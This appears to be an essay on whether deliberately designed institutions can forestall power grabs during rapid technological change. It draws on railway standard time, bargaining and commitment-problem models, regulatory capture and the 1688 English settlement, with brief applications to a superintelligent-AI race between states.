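# Can Deliberate Institutions Preempt Ad Hoc Power During Rapid Technological Transitions?

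## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

When a technology changes quickly, there is often a governance gap, a period when people can do important things with it before any settled rule or authority covers them. Someone usually decides how people use the technology during the gap, perhaps the company that owns the equipment or the army that holds the weapon. This is ad hoc power, control that goes to whoever can take it, without prior authorisation or agreed limits. The alternative is a deliberate institution, a body or set of rules that people design to decide who may do what, with some means of enforcement. Preempting ad hoc power means having working rules in place before it forms, rather than displacing or restraining it afterwards.

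A common pessimistic view holds that preemption is hopeless because the strongest party always fills the gap. This view combines three claims: a gap opens, the strongest party fills it, and that party keeps the control it gains. Each can be false on its own. Existing law may already cover the new device, so no gap opens. If a gap does open, a city council may fill it, or nobody may. A dominant firm may take control and hold it for thirty years, then lose it to a legislature.

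The word "always" also matters, because if the sequence happens every time, one sound counterexample refutes the view. A weaker version says that the sequence happens unless something prevents it. A counterexample to that version only raises the questions of what prevented the sequence and how often that can be repeated. An essay on the law and policy site Just Security makes a weak version of the claim about AI, that those with the most leverage to regulate it have the least interest in doing so. But the same essay holds that most existing laws can already govern most uses of AI.

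"Strongest" also needs defining. Formal rules assign de jure power, while de facto power comes from money, force, knowledge or organisation, regardless of those rules. The pessimistic view concerns de facto power. It is worth testing only if an observer could have identified the strongest party beforehand, because calling whoever ends up in control the strongest makes the claim true by definition.

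Both sides have an argument about timing. Pessimists point to the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot credibly promise not to. Optimists reply that early bargainers often work under a veil of uncertainty, meaning that they agree on rules before they know who will benefit. A party that may turn out to be the loser has a reason to want limits on the winner. Those limits must still hold once the winner is strong, and they might if they are self-enforcing, meaning that the strong obey because others would act together against a breach. Even an institution that lasts can fail through capture, when the parties it should constrain come to steer it. The extreme case in current debate is an intelligence explosion, very fast AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research, which would leave little time for this bargaining.

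### Why gaps open

The usual explanation is the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than law and administration. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* attributes the widening mismatch to accelerating innovation combined with gridlocked legislatures, ossified regulation and slow courts. As a result, outdated rules govern some problems, and others get no meaningful oversight. Ad hoc power has more room where oversight is completely absent, because an outdated rule at least leaves some official with jurisdiction.

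In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, the American policy analyst Adam Thierer gives some of the reasons why the US government struggles to keep up with new technology. Congress has few staff and a short legislative calendar, and by the time its members understand one technology, a more pressing one has taken its place. Members also prefer to pass hard questions to agencies, whose divisions still follow the boundaries of older industries. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that officials had never updated 68 per cent of federal regulations and had updated another 17 per cent only once. This is weak evidence that the regulations are outdated, since an unrevised rule may still work well.

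The strongest party does not necessarily step in. In Thierer's view, "soft law" already fills much of the space: codes of conduct, technical standards, private certification, and negotiations that agencies convene among firms and other interested groups. These arrangements are harder to enforce than statutes, and a code that the dominant firm writes for itself would still be ad hoc power. Geoff Mulgan, in Nesta's *Governance sinkholes*, gives more weight to new public bodies. Industrial cities exposed millions of people to pollution, crime and disease, and societies responded with police forces, inspectorates and public health authorities. London's "big stink" of 1858 led to a sewer network that the city still uses. Mulgan also observes that private companies offering stop-gaps for handling public data have usually been held back by their limited legitimacy. His examples are evidence against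 the idea that private strength decides the outcome, but they are poor examples of preemption, because the institutions came after the damage.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Faster legislatures would still face a dilemma. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can control a technology in its early stages but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify controlling it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), quote him as saying that once the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

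Collingridge's own example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, designers could have changed the car easily, but nobody could have foreseen its effects on air quality or social life. Today those effects are plain, but the car is hard to change because it is entrenched. Other technologies depend on it, so changing it means changing many others, and people whose income depends on it will defend it.

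Collingridge thought better forecasting was bound to fail as a remedy. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices whose mistakes they could discover quickly and undo, both at little expense. In practice this favours many small units over a few large ones, and counts against projects with long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. His examples of inflexible technology included nuclear power and the American space shuttle. He accepted that flexibility is expensive.

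Croy objects that developers can't know this expense when they decide whether to pay for reversibility. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. The mistakes might also prove too minor to justify the expense. Croy proposes instead that some of the options under development be reversible, which requires less foresight than insisting that all of them be. His objection weakens the advice but doesn't defeat it, since a developer can often see that one design is easier to withdraw than another without knowing what will go wrong. Genus and Stirling raise a problem more closely related to power. They argue that Collingridge gives little guidance on who counts as an affected party, or on how affected parties can influence a decision when others are much stronger. A decision may be easy to reverse and still stand because the only party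 able to reverse it likes the result.

The dilemma is overstated if it means that control is impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about forty years of mainly environmental and safety regulation and finds considerable success. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm through a mechanism scientists already understood, as when a new engine emits a known pollutant. Millions of dirty cars were already on the road before regulators acted, but they did eventually get emissions down. Tighter controls on coal-fired power reduced estimated annual deaths in the United States from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010. The article also counts civil aviation and nuclear power as successes, because a limited number of competent operators could build in several layers of protection. Control was harder when the mechanism of harm was new,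 when the risk depended on how people or governments would respond, and when the technology was a diffuse and loosely defined capability.

The article concedes that regulating late is good enough only if the harm is reversible. In its account, advocates of regulation often lose their first attempt or two and win as the evidence accumulates. This pattern is encouraging when the opponents are polluters, who mostly want to keep selling something, but it is less informative about a party that could use the technology itself to prevent later attempts.

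### Railway time, 1883 to 1918

The American adoption of standard time is a small case that shows how the claim and its terms fit together. Towns once set their clocks by the sun, and each railway ran on the time of some city on its line. Local time shifts by four minutes for each degree of longitude. Bartky (1989), in *The Adoption of Standard Time*, counts forty-nine railway times in use just before the reform, touching or overlapping at about three hundred points.

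No national law covered civil time, but public bodies had begun to act. Connecticut made New York City time its state standard in 1881. In December of that year the Naval Observatory had a bill introduced in the House to make Washington time the standard for official purposes, but the bill died the following summer. William F. Allen, secretary of an association of railway managers called the General Time Convention, followed these efforts closely. In April 1883 he urged the managers to "settle this question among ourselves" and not leave it to the state legislatures.

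Milliken (2024), in *Whose Time is it Anyway?*, a short history for the Law Library of Congress, describes the muddled timetables that popular accounts say the reform cured, but also the companies' fear that government intervention would cut into profits. Bartky goes further and argues that the railways did not need standard time to run their trains. White (2005), in *The Economics of Time Zones*, concludes that their main motive was to forestall public adoption of a standard that would not suit them. Allen's plan accordingly grouped the lines into five zones an hour apart, with boundaries where trains already changed from one time to another.

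The companies could reset their own clocks but could not order cities to follow. White models the difficulty as a coordination game. A city that switches gains *nα − c*, where *n* is the number of other cities that switch, *α* is the value it places on each of them switching, and *c* is what it loses by switching. With two cities and *α* = 1, each gets 1 − *c* if both switch, a city that switches alone gets −*c*, and a city that stays put gets 0. As long as *c* is below 1, "both switch" and "neither switches" are both stable, because neither city gains by changing its choice alone.

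The railways' solution was to persuade large cities to announce the change publicly, which lowered a city's payoff by some amount *m*. A city that announced the change but did not switch would end up with −*m*, compared with 0 if it had said nothing. Its neighbours could therefore infer that it meant to switch, and they then did better by switching too. White admits that the record of why particular cities cooperated is incomplete, and some of the persuasion was cruder than in the model. A vice-president of the Pennsylvania Railroad offered to arrange "some little pressure" on the managers of Western Union, the telegraph company that sold New York its local time.

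The railways switched to standard time at noon on Sunday 18 November 1883. White reports that seventy of the hundred principal American cities adopted it at once, and Bartky gives seventy-eight by the following April. Resistance was concentrated near the edges of the zones, where the new time differed most from solar time. Savannah tried the new time, found its sunsets more than half an hour earlier by the clock, and went back. Detroit kept local time, and Bangor's mayor vetoed the change. In 1889 a Georgia court refused to let one industry's standard replace the one state law recognised. Parrish (2003), in *Litigating Time in America at the Turn of the Twentieth Century*, finds at least sixteen cases in which American courts struggled with inconsistent ways of telling time. The railways had great de facto power over the nation's clocks, though their de jure power covered only their own.

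Congress did not legislate until 1918, when it kept the hourly zones and gave authority over their boundaries to the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator. The commission moved many of the boundaries and stopped running them through the middle of cities. Railways got exceptions that let them keep using one zone's time past a boundary until a convenient stopping point. The U.S. Code still reflects the railways' preferences by requiring the Secretary of Transportation to consider carriers' "existing junction points and division points" when setting the limits of a zone.

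Private power thus filled a gap, did little harm, and gave way to public authority thirty-five years later. The case counts against any claim that whoever holds power first keeps all of it. It is a weak test, though, because nearly everyone gains from agreeing on the time, and the companies gave up little of value when the commission took over the map. The companies had also acted early because they expected legislatures to act, so the prospect of law shaped the private arrangement long before any national law existed.

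### Four outcomes

Histories of this kind can end in several ways, and the word "institution" hides the differences.

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Preempted | Working rules are in place before anyone holds ad hoc power. |
| Displaced later | Someone takes ad hoc power, and an institution afterwards removes it or transfers it. |
| Formalised as it stood | Someone takes ad hoc power, and the law then confirms the arrangement largely unchanged. |
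| Captured | An institution formally holds the power, but the parties it should constrain steer it. |

A real case can fit more than one row of the table. Congress formalised the railways' system of zones and also displaced the companies from control of the boundaries. Formalisation and capture can look alike because the same party is content in both. They differ in whether the institution can rule against that party on something the party cares about. The table does not rank the outcomes by merit. Collingridge's dilemma implies that early rules may be bad, and a private standard that Congress later adopts may serve the public well enough.

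### What would count as evidence

No single kind of evidence can settle the matter. Formal models can show whether a rule binding the strong is possible under stated assumptions about strength and bargaining, but not how often those assumptions hold. Historical cases supply the order of events and the motives, as Allen's letters and speeches do. However, writers remember dramatic seizures of power better than seizures that never happened, and successful preemption may leave little to write about. Statistics across many countries help estimate frequency, but countries that adopt strict limits on power might have behaved well without them. Experiments and role-playing exercises let researchers change one condition at a time, but the players risk very little. The record of AI governance concerns the technology now at issue, though it is short and unfinished.

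The best evidence against the pessimistic view would be cases in which rules were working before anyone could take control, and in which a party that observers had already identified as the strongest obeyed them even though doing so hurt its interests. Many such cases would count against even the weak version of the view, especially if they shared conditions that people could create deliberately. There would be less reason to trust deliberate institutions if the rules held only while the strong had nothing to gain by breaking them, or if bodies that looked independent yielded the first time a powerful member badly wanted something.

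## Models in which the strongest party prevails

Economists and political scientists have built several models in which formal rules fail to restrain the strong. Depending on the model, the strong may be a country whose military advantage is about to disappear, or a few landowners who are better organised than everyone else. Each result depends on an assumed condition that an institution might be able to change.

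### Promises that a rising power will later break

Fighting is wasteful, so two rational sides should be able to find a division of the spoils that both prefer to a fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon asks why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes the general setting, in which two sides share a benefit that renews every period and neither can commit to future divisions. Either side can use force to lock in an expected share, but force destroys part of the benefit. The share each side could lock in changes over time.

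In a simple version, the benefit is worth 1 per period, and each side values next period's benefits at *δ* times this period's, so the whole flow is worth 1/(1 − *δ*). One side is declining and would win a fight with probability *p* now but only *p′* next period. A fight destroys a fraction *d* of the flow, and the winner takes the rest.

By fighting now, the declining side can expect *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *δ*). To prevent the fight, the rising side can hand over at most the whole of this period's benefit, which is 1. It may promise more for later, but once it is stronger it will pay only enough to prevent a fight at the new odds. The declining side therefore accepts a deal only if

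*p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *δ*) ≤ 1 + *δp′*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *δ*),

which simplifies to

*p* − *δp′* ≤ (1 − *δ*)/(1 − *d*).

Let *δ* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.2, so the right-hand side is 0.125. If the declining side's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.2 in one step, the left-hand side is 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.42, which exceeds 0.125, and the deal fails. Fighting is worth 4.8 to the declining side, while the best credible offer is worth 2.44. The rising side expects only 3.2 from the fight. If it could commit to paying 0.48 in every period, the declining side would do as well as by fighting, and the rising side would keep 5.2. Without that commitment, both sides know that it would pay only 0.16 per period from the second period on.

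If the same fall happens in eight steps of 0.05, the deal holds throughout, because the left-hand side is largest at the start, when it is 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.105. The rising side gives the declining side 0.84 in the first period, a little less in each of the next seven, down to 0.56, and 0.16 in every period after that. The total shift in power is the same as before, so whether the deal holds depends on the speed of the change as well as its size. A slow change prevents the fight, but the declining side still ends up just as weak.

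The exact threshold depends on who makes the offers. In Powell's version, the declining side makes them and can claim what both sides save by not fighting. The limit is then 1/(1 − *d*) − *δ*, or 0.35 with these numbers, and the sudden fall still breaks the deal while the gradual one does not. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* has the rising side make the offers, and its condition has the same form as the simple one above. A sudden fall from 0.6 to 0.35 gives 0.285, which lies between the two limits, so it breaks the deal only if the rising side makes the offers. A rule about who proposes terms could therefore save some bargains, though somebody would have to enforce that rule too.

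Fearon points out that the declining side in this model attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects to be attacked later. His example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to the promise. Fearon doubts that this alone caused the war, but thinks it made Germany's leaders more willing to risk it.

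*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) also finds this mechanism in other scholars' models of coups, civil wars and party politics. In one of these, by Rui de Figueiredo, a party that seldom wins elections takes office. It expects its opponents to return soon and overturn its policies, so it protects its policies with rigid procedures that are hard to undo, even though it would prefer flexible ones if it could count on staying in power. This complicates the contrast between ad hoc power and deliberate institutions, because a party can use a brief time in office to design the rules that bind its successors. De Figueiredo found that fiscal conservatives in American states were more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor veto individual spending items, when their political position was weak.

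The result depends on the assumption that nobody can enforce a promise about the future. Fearon says explicitly that the dilemma arises when no third party can guarantee agreements. Such a guarantor would remove the dilemma, as would a self-enforcing rule. The rising side can also partly remedy it by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. Fearon reads this into the old European practice of territorial "compensation", in which a state that gained land was expected to let its rivals gain some too. In Powell's later chapter, anything that lets the rising side pay more up front, such as access to loans or foreign aid, also helps.

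The model requires large, rapid shifts in power, and Powell acknowledges that it does not explain what causes them. When the strategic environment is stable, patient parties can sustain efficient bargains. Powell suspects that differences in economic growth change military power too slowly to cause war through this mechanism, and notes that a state facing a sudden shift could spend more on arms to offset it. He thinks the evidence is strongest in legislatures, where a single election can turn a minority into a majority. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the models do not explain how fighting resolves the commitment problem. In the simple version above, fighting resolves it by assumption, because the winner takes everything and the game ends.

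A new technology could cause the sudden shift in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states that compete to build superintelligent AI. The essay puts the chance above 50 per cent that the only country with such AI could overpower all others, after which nobody could punish it for breaking earlier treaties. Rivals might therefore attack first, even though they would gladly accept a guaranteed share of the gains. The essay offers little support for its probability estimate. It notes that satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not the algorithms running in it, so rivals might disagree about whether a shift was coming, whereas in the model they always agree.

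### Elites that buy back lost power

*Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2008) models a case in which reform happens but the old elite works around it, whereas the commitment problem concerns bargains that never form. The model has a small number *M* of landowners and a very large number of workers. The labour market can be competitive or repressive. Under repression, landowners use political power to hold wages down to what workers could earn producing on their own. Total output is the same either way, so the two groups are in conflict only over how it is divided.

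At the start of each period the country is either a democracy or not. Each landowner decides how much to spend on de facto power, for example on lobbying, bribes or paramilitary forces. The landowners' combined power is their total spending multiplied by *φ*, the power that each unit of spending buys. Workers are too numerous to organise reliably, so their de facto power is a random amount *ω*. In a democracy they also have a fixed amount *η* of de jure power. The side with more total power chooses the labour market for this period and the political regime for the next.

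Each landowner spends up to the point where one more unit of money raises the chance of winning by just enough to pay for itself. The prize for winning is the same in both regimes: higher rents now, and a better starting position next period. The landowners therefore aim for the same chance of winning in both regimes, and in a democracy they must spend more to get it. If *θ*(*N*) is what each spends without democracy and *θ*(*D*) what each spends with it, then

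*θ*(*D*) = *θ*(*N*) + *η*/(*φM*).

With ten landowners, *φ* = 2 and *η* = 4, each landowner spends an extra 0.2, for a total of 2. This gives them 4 more units of power, which exactly cancels what the workers gained from democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance. The regime changes from time to time, but the probability of labour repression is the same in both regimes.

Invariance means that reform does not change the landowners' probability of winning. That probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, so workers sometimes prevail and get a competitive market. The landowners are more likely to win when there are fewer of them, because each is then less tempted to leave the spending to others. They are also more likely to win when they are more patient or stand to gain more from repression. More surprisingly, a moderate increase in the workers' de jure power makes elite control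 more likely, because the landowners then lose more under democracy and invest more in avoiding it.

The exact cancellation depends on assuming that money buys power at a constant rate, that this rate is the same in both regimes, and that democracy adds a fixed amount to the workers' power. Acemoglu and Robinson show that if democratic institutions make bribery or violence less effective, so that *φ* is lower in a democracy, the elite wins less often there and democracies tend to stay democratic. The same is true if a newly victorious elite cannot reverse economic institutions at once. In both cases, spending offsets only part of the reform.

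Invariance can also fail if *η* is very large. A single landowner's contribution may then have no chance of changing who prevails in a democracy, so no landowner contributes and democracy becomes permanent. Under the same conditions, it may also be possible that they all contribute and often win. Which outcome occurs depends on what the landowners expect of each other. A reform big enough to make resistance look pointless may therefore succeed, while a moderate one may lead landowners to spend more on resisting it.

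In another version of the model, overthrowing a regime takes more power than influencing its economic policy. This produces what Acemoglu and Robinson call captured democracy, in which elections continue but the landowning elite gets its preferred labour market even more often than it would without democracy. The elite has an extra motive to spend in a democracy because money that is not enough to overthrow the regime may still be enough to control policy. Citizens still defend the democracy because they value it for other reasons. Without a further assumption about how the workers' power varies, democracy may not increase the elite's control over policy.

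Acemoglu and Robinson's main historical example is the American South. Slavery ended in 1865 and freed men gained the vote, yet a low-wage plantation economy survived. Southern income per head, about 70 per cent of the national average before the Civil War, fell to about half and stayed there until the 1940s. In 1900 Kentucky was the only Southern state with a compulsory schooling law, while all but two states elsewhere had one. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the persistence to the planters' de facto power, though they say they are not testing their model. Historians disagree about why Southern incomes fell. In the model, political reform is more likely to last if reformers also limit the elite's methods of control or reduce the profits of repression than if they only extend the vote.

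### Owners who do not want the law

In *After the Big Bang?*, Karla Hoff and Joseph Stiglitz (2004) examine people who have just acquired power and might be expected to welcome limits on it. When Russia rapidly privatised state firms in the 1990s, many reformers accepted that the early distribution would be messy and expected the new owners to demand courts and enforceable property rights to protect their gains. Broad demand for the rule of law did not appear, and Hoff and Stiglitz built a model to explain why.

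An owner in the model can build up a firm or strip it, which means selling what is valuable and moving the money somewhere safe. Building pays well only if the rule of law arrives. Suppose building yields 10 with the rule of law and 2 without it, while stripping yields 5 either way. An owner who thinks the rule of law will arrive with probability *π* expects 10*π* + 2(1 − *π*) from building. This is more than 5 only if *π* is above 0.375, so an owner with a lower estimate strips the firm.

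The numbers are only an illustration, but they imply that stripping has a political effect. The chance that the rule of law arrives, *π*, depends on how many owners demand it, and owners who have stripped their firms have less reason to demand it. They have little left in the firm for a court to protect, and they may gain from more time without legal limits. If most owners expect the law to stay weak, they strip their firms, demand for the rule of law falls, and the law stays weak. If they had all expected strong law, they might all have built up their firms and been richer. No single owner can bring this about, because one more owner's demand hardly changes *π*.

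Handing out control first and writing the rules later can change what rules the new holders of control want, which is a sharper warning about timing than the pacing problem. The result assumes that the law depends on the owners' demand for it. If a government, a foreign lender or a treaty had made the arrival of courts nearly certain beforehand, *π* would have been high and building would have paid. The model shows that owners may fail to demand the rule of law even when it would benefit them, but surveys of firms in post-communist countries are better suited to measuring how common this was.

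### Early leads that last

In the models so far, power persists because somebody works to keep it. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed that an early lead can also last without anybody defending it. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), people arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies. Half naturally prefer A and half B, but each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

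Suppose a person's natural preference for technology B over technology A is worth 5, and each earlier adopter adds 1 to a technology's value. Once A leads B by more than five adopters, even people who naturally prefer B choose A, so everyone chooses A from then on. Because people arrive in random order, one technology eventually gets such a lead, but which one depends on chance. The winner may be the worse technology in the long run.

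In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) argues that self-reinforcing processes are especially common in politics. People organise their lives around existing rules, and setting up a rival organisation is hard unless many others join. Those who hold authority can also use it to change the rules in their favour, enlarging a small initial advantage. Politicians seldom look far beyond the next election, so they have little reason to accept immediate losses for a reform whose benefits come later.

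This argument supports only part of the pessimistic view. It explains how a party keeps control, but in Arthur's model the party that gets control first may have been lucky. The argument also applies to deliberate institutions. If early arrangements are hard to dislodge, a public rule that arrives first gains the same advantage as a private one. That is a reason to want rules early and to worry about bad ones, as Collingridge did about the car.

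Lock-in depends on returns that keep increasing and on people choosing separately. A lead is much less secure when users can agree to move together, or when somebody large enough can organise them, as the American railways did with standard time. The railways were powerful private parties, so escaping lock-in may not settle who decides what users move to next.

### Regulation that serves the regulated

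A regulator set up in time may still end up serving the industry it regulates. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation because they want it. The state can keep out new competitors, restrict substitutes and fix prices, which a firm cannot do for itself. In return, an industry can give politicians the votes and money they need.

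The public often loses from such bargains but has little reason to resist them. A rule might cost ten million people one dollar each and give the whole sum to ten firms. Each firm would gain a million dollars and could afford lawyers to defend the rule. Each citizen would spend more than a dollar's worth of time just finding out about it. The landowners in Acemoglu and Robinson's model benefit from the same advantage of small groups.

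Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways hauled freight over long distances and were less threatened by trucks. This is reasonable evidence that interests shaped the rules, but weaker evidence that a single industry controls its regulator, because farmers and railways wanted opposite things and the outcome varied with the strength of each. Stigler's result depends on the beneficiaries being concentrated and organised while everyone else stays uninformed and passive. A scandal, a rival industry or a determined campaign group can change those conditions. The theory fits poorly with American limits on pollution from cars and power stations, which imposed costs on concentrated industries for the benefit of a dispersed public.

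Daniel Carpenter and David Moss took up this variation in their edited collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). They accept that capture happens but think people diagnose it too readily. A rule that an industry likes may also serve the public, and a regulator may fail because it lacks money or has confused instructions. They argue that to show capture, an investigator must identify the public interest and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about. In one chapter, Christopher Carrigan applies similar scrutiny to the agency that oversaw American offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. He puts more weight on the conflicting tasks and priorities that politicians had given the agency than on capture by oil companies.

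Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, in which industry influence makes the regulation worse but the public is still better off with it. Strong capture may justify abolishing an agency, while weak capture calls for repairing it. Possible repairs include outside review of an agency's decisions, advice from a wider range of experts, and a formal role for consumer representatives. Daniel Schwarcz examines the last of these in a chapter on American insurance regulation.

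The reply is a persuasive argument that capture is not inevitable, but the book's cases come mostly from established industries in the United States, where newspapers, courts and rival firms can monitor a regulator. The book's remedies also depend on outsiders who understand an industry well enough to dispute its claims, and when a technology is very new, most people who understand it may work for the firms that sell it.

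## Models in which early rules hold

A party that may become the strongest can defeat a rule by refusing to agree to it, or by agreeing and then breaking it after winning. Some models describe conditions that give such a party reason to accept the rule and keep it.

### Agreeing before anyone knows the winner

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explain why selfish people might agree on fair rules. A constitution governs a long series of later decisions, and nobody can be sure of being on the winning side of each, so people who expect to lose some votes have a selfish reason to want protection for minorities. This veil of uncertainty is thinner when people can already guess their position, as a large landowner can when the rule concerns land taxes.

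*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) applies this reasoning to a race between the United States and China to build superintelligent AI. The two countries could agree now that whichever wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of all power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of everything. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

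Whether the parties would prefer the guarantee depends on how quickly extra power loses its value. Suppose a share *x* is worth √*x*, so that four times as much power is worth twice as much. The guaranteed 20 per cent share is then worth √0.2, or 0.447, while a 20 per cent chance of everything is worth 0.2. A party that puts its chance of winning at *p* values the race at *p*, so it leaves the pact once *p* exceeds about 45 per cent. If extra power keeps its full value, so that a share *x* is worth *x*, the party leaves once *p* exceeds 20 per cent.

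The terms of the pact also matter, because even quite overconfident rivals can be willing to sign one that leaves the winner most of the prize. Suppose the winner keeps 80 per cent and the loser gets 20. For a party that values a share *x* at √*x* and has a chance *p* of winning, the pact is worth 0.894*p* + 0.447(1 − *p*), which is more than *p* until *p* reaches about 81 per cent. A party that values each share at *x* would sign if its chance were below 50 per cent. Two rivals who each believed they had a 75 per cent chance would both sign if they valued shares at √*x*, even though they could not both be right.

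The square root may understate how much ambitious people value a larger share. Someone who wants comfort and safety gains little from a second continent, but someone who wants to convert the world to a doctrine may value the last fifth of it as much as the first. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that superintelligence would create so much wealth that a leader should gladly settle for 80 per cent of it. But with √*x*, the total amount of wealth makes no difference, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison equally. Their argument works only if people can come close to having all they want. If *x* is worth *x*/(1 + *x*), for example, and the total becomes ten times larger, the point at which a party abandons a flat 20 per cent share rises from 33 to 73 per cent. The argument applies better to wealth than to power over other people, which cannot grow tenfold for everyone.

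MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar argument about power within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government, but once the likely winners know who they are, they will resist such limits. This is a good reason to write rules early, but it doesn't solve the commitment problem of getting people to keep them later. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that making such promises credible is very hard.

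### Why a winner might comply

In the political scientist Barry Weingast's model, from *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), officials respect limits only when it is in their own interest. Citizens can make it so by resisting together, but they have to agree on when to resist.

Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, assign numerical payoffs to a version of Weingast's game with a ruler and two citizens, A and B. The ruler moves first and can leave both citizens alone, rob both, or rob one and share the proceeds with the other. A citizen who is robbed loses 6, half of which is wasted. A citizen who resists loses 1, and resistance works only if both citizens resist. If the ruler leaves both alone and neither resists, the ruler gets 6 and each citizen gets 8. The other payoffs follow, in the order ruler,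 A, B.

| Ruler's choice | Neither resists | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rob both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Rob A and pay B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |

If the ruler robs both and A expects B to resist, A gets 7 by resisting and 2 by submitting. If A expects B to submit, resisting gets A only 1, so A submits too. Joint resistance and joint submission are therefore both stable. A ruler who expects submission gets 12 by robbing both, while one who expects resistance does better to leave them alone and take 6.

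A written limit can decide which pattern prevails, even with no police to enforce it, because A and B both know in advance which acts call for resistance, and each knows that the other knows. Chen and Ordeshook (1994) add that negotiating an agreement can create this shared expectation. Dragu and Polborn (2013) apply the idea to the officials a ruler would ask to carry out abuses. Well-publicised human rights laws can lead each official to expect colleagues to refuse, though this protection would weaken if AI could do the officials' work.

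The ruler does better by robbing A and paying B than by robbing everyone. B then gets 9 by submitting and at most 8 by resisting. A selfish B submits whatever A does, so A submits as well. In a single encounter, no wording of the rule changes this, and B's promise to help A would not be credible.

Weingast relies on the fact that rulers and citizens meet repeatedly. Suppose A and B resist every breach, but if either of them ever fails to, they stop cooperating and the ruler robs both from then on. By submitting, B gets 9 now and 2 in every later period. By resisting, B gets 7 now and 8 later. If B values next period's payoff at *δ* times this period's, B resists when

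7 + 8*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 9 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which means when *δ* is at least 0.25. Even a rather impatient B would help A.

Cason and Mui point out that repetition can also help the ruler. The ruler can keep robbing A and paying B, and threaten to rob B instead if B ever resists. B then gets 9 in every period by submitting, compared with 8 under a ruler who robbed nobody, so a selfish B submits, however patient. A B who dislikes seeing A robbed may still not resist, for fear that A would not resist on B's behalf. The limit is therefore safest when B doubts that the ruler will keep paying. The commitment problem then weakens the ruler, who has trouble buying allies without credible promises.

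Levinson (2011) asks why anyone should expect courts, constitutions and other institutions to be more stable than the political commitments they are supposed to protect. In Weingast's game, a rule lasts only as long as enough people expect each other to defend it. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extend this account to law in general, which ordinary people can enforce by refusing to deal with offenders. They find that this works only if the rules are clear, stable, open and universal, but concede that they cannot yet explain how to build legal order where none exists, which is the task facing anyone who wants to preempt ad hoc power.

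### England after 1688

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989), the best-known historical application, describes how England's Stuart kings, who came to the throne in 1603, ran short of money. They sold land that had supplied about half of the Crown's yearly revenue and demanded loans under threat. In 1604–5 the Crown borrowed £111,891, nominally for one year, and still owed £20,363 in December 1609.

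A ruler who hopes to borrow again has some reason to repay. North and Weingast argue that this incentive is not enough, because a ruler fighting for survival cares little about future loans. In the game, war lowers *δ*. Rulers also turned on their lenders when a better source of money appeared. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale.

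In the revolution of 1688, William III and Mary II replaced James II. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements, and Parliament represented people with wealth to lose. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years, which North and Weingast take as a sign that lenders had come to trust the state. They acknowledge that their account has strong elements of "Whig" history because it concentrates on the problems the winners wanted to solve.

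Other historians doubt that so much changed. Sussman and Yafeh (2002), in *Constitutions and commitment*, find that British interest rates stayed fairly high for much of the eighteenth century and rose and fell with political instability. British rates also moved in step with Dutch rates, which an English constitutional reform should not have affected much. British government debt remained low for nearly a century. This is a serious problem for the claim about lenders' trust, although a tenfold rise from a small base can still leave a small debt. Other critics argue that the important fiscal changes came gradually, during the Civil War and after the monarchy returned in 1660.

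Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, defends a narrower version of the original argument. Cox accepts that many of the rules had precedents, but argues that both sides overlooked the expiry dates that Parliament put on taxes. Charles II and James II had received the customs revenue for life. Parliament gave it to William for six months, then for another six months, and then for terms of one, four and five years.

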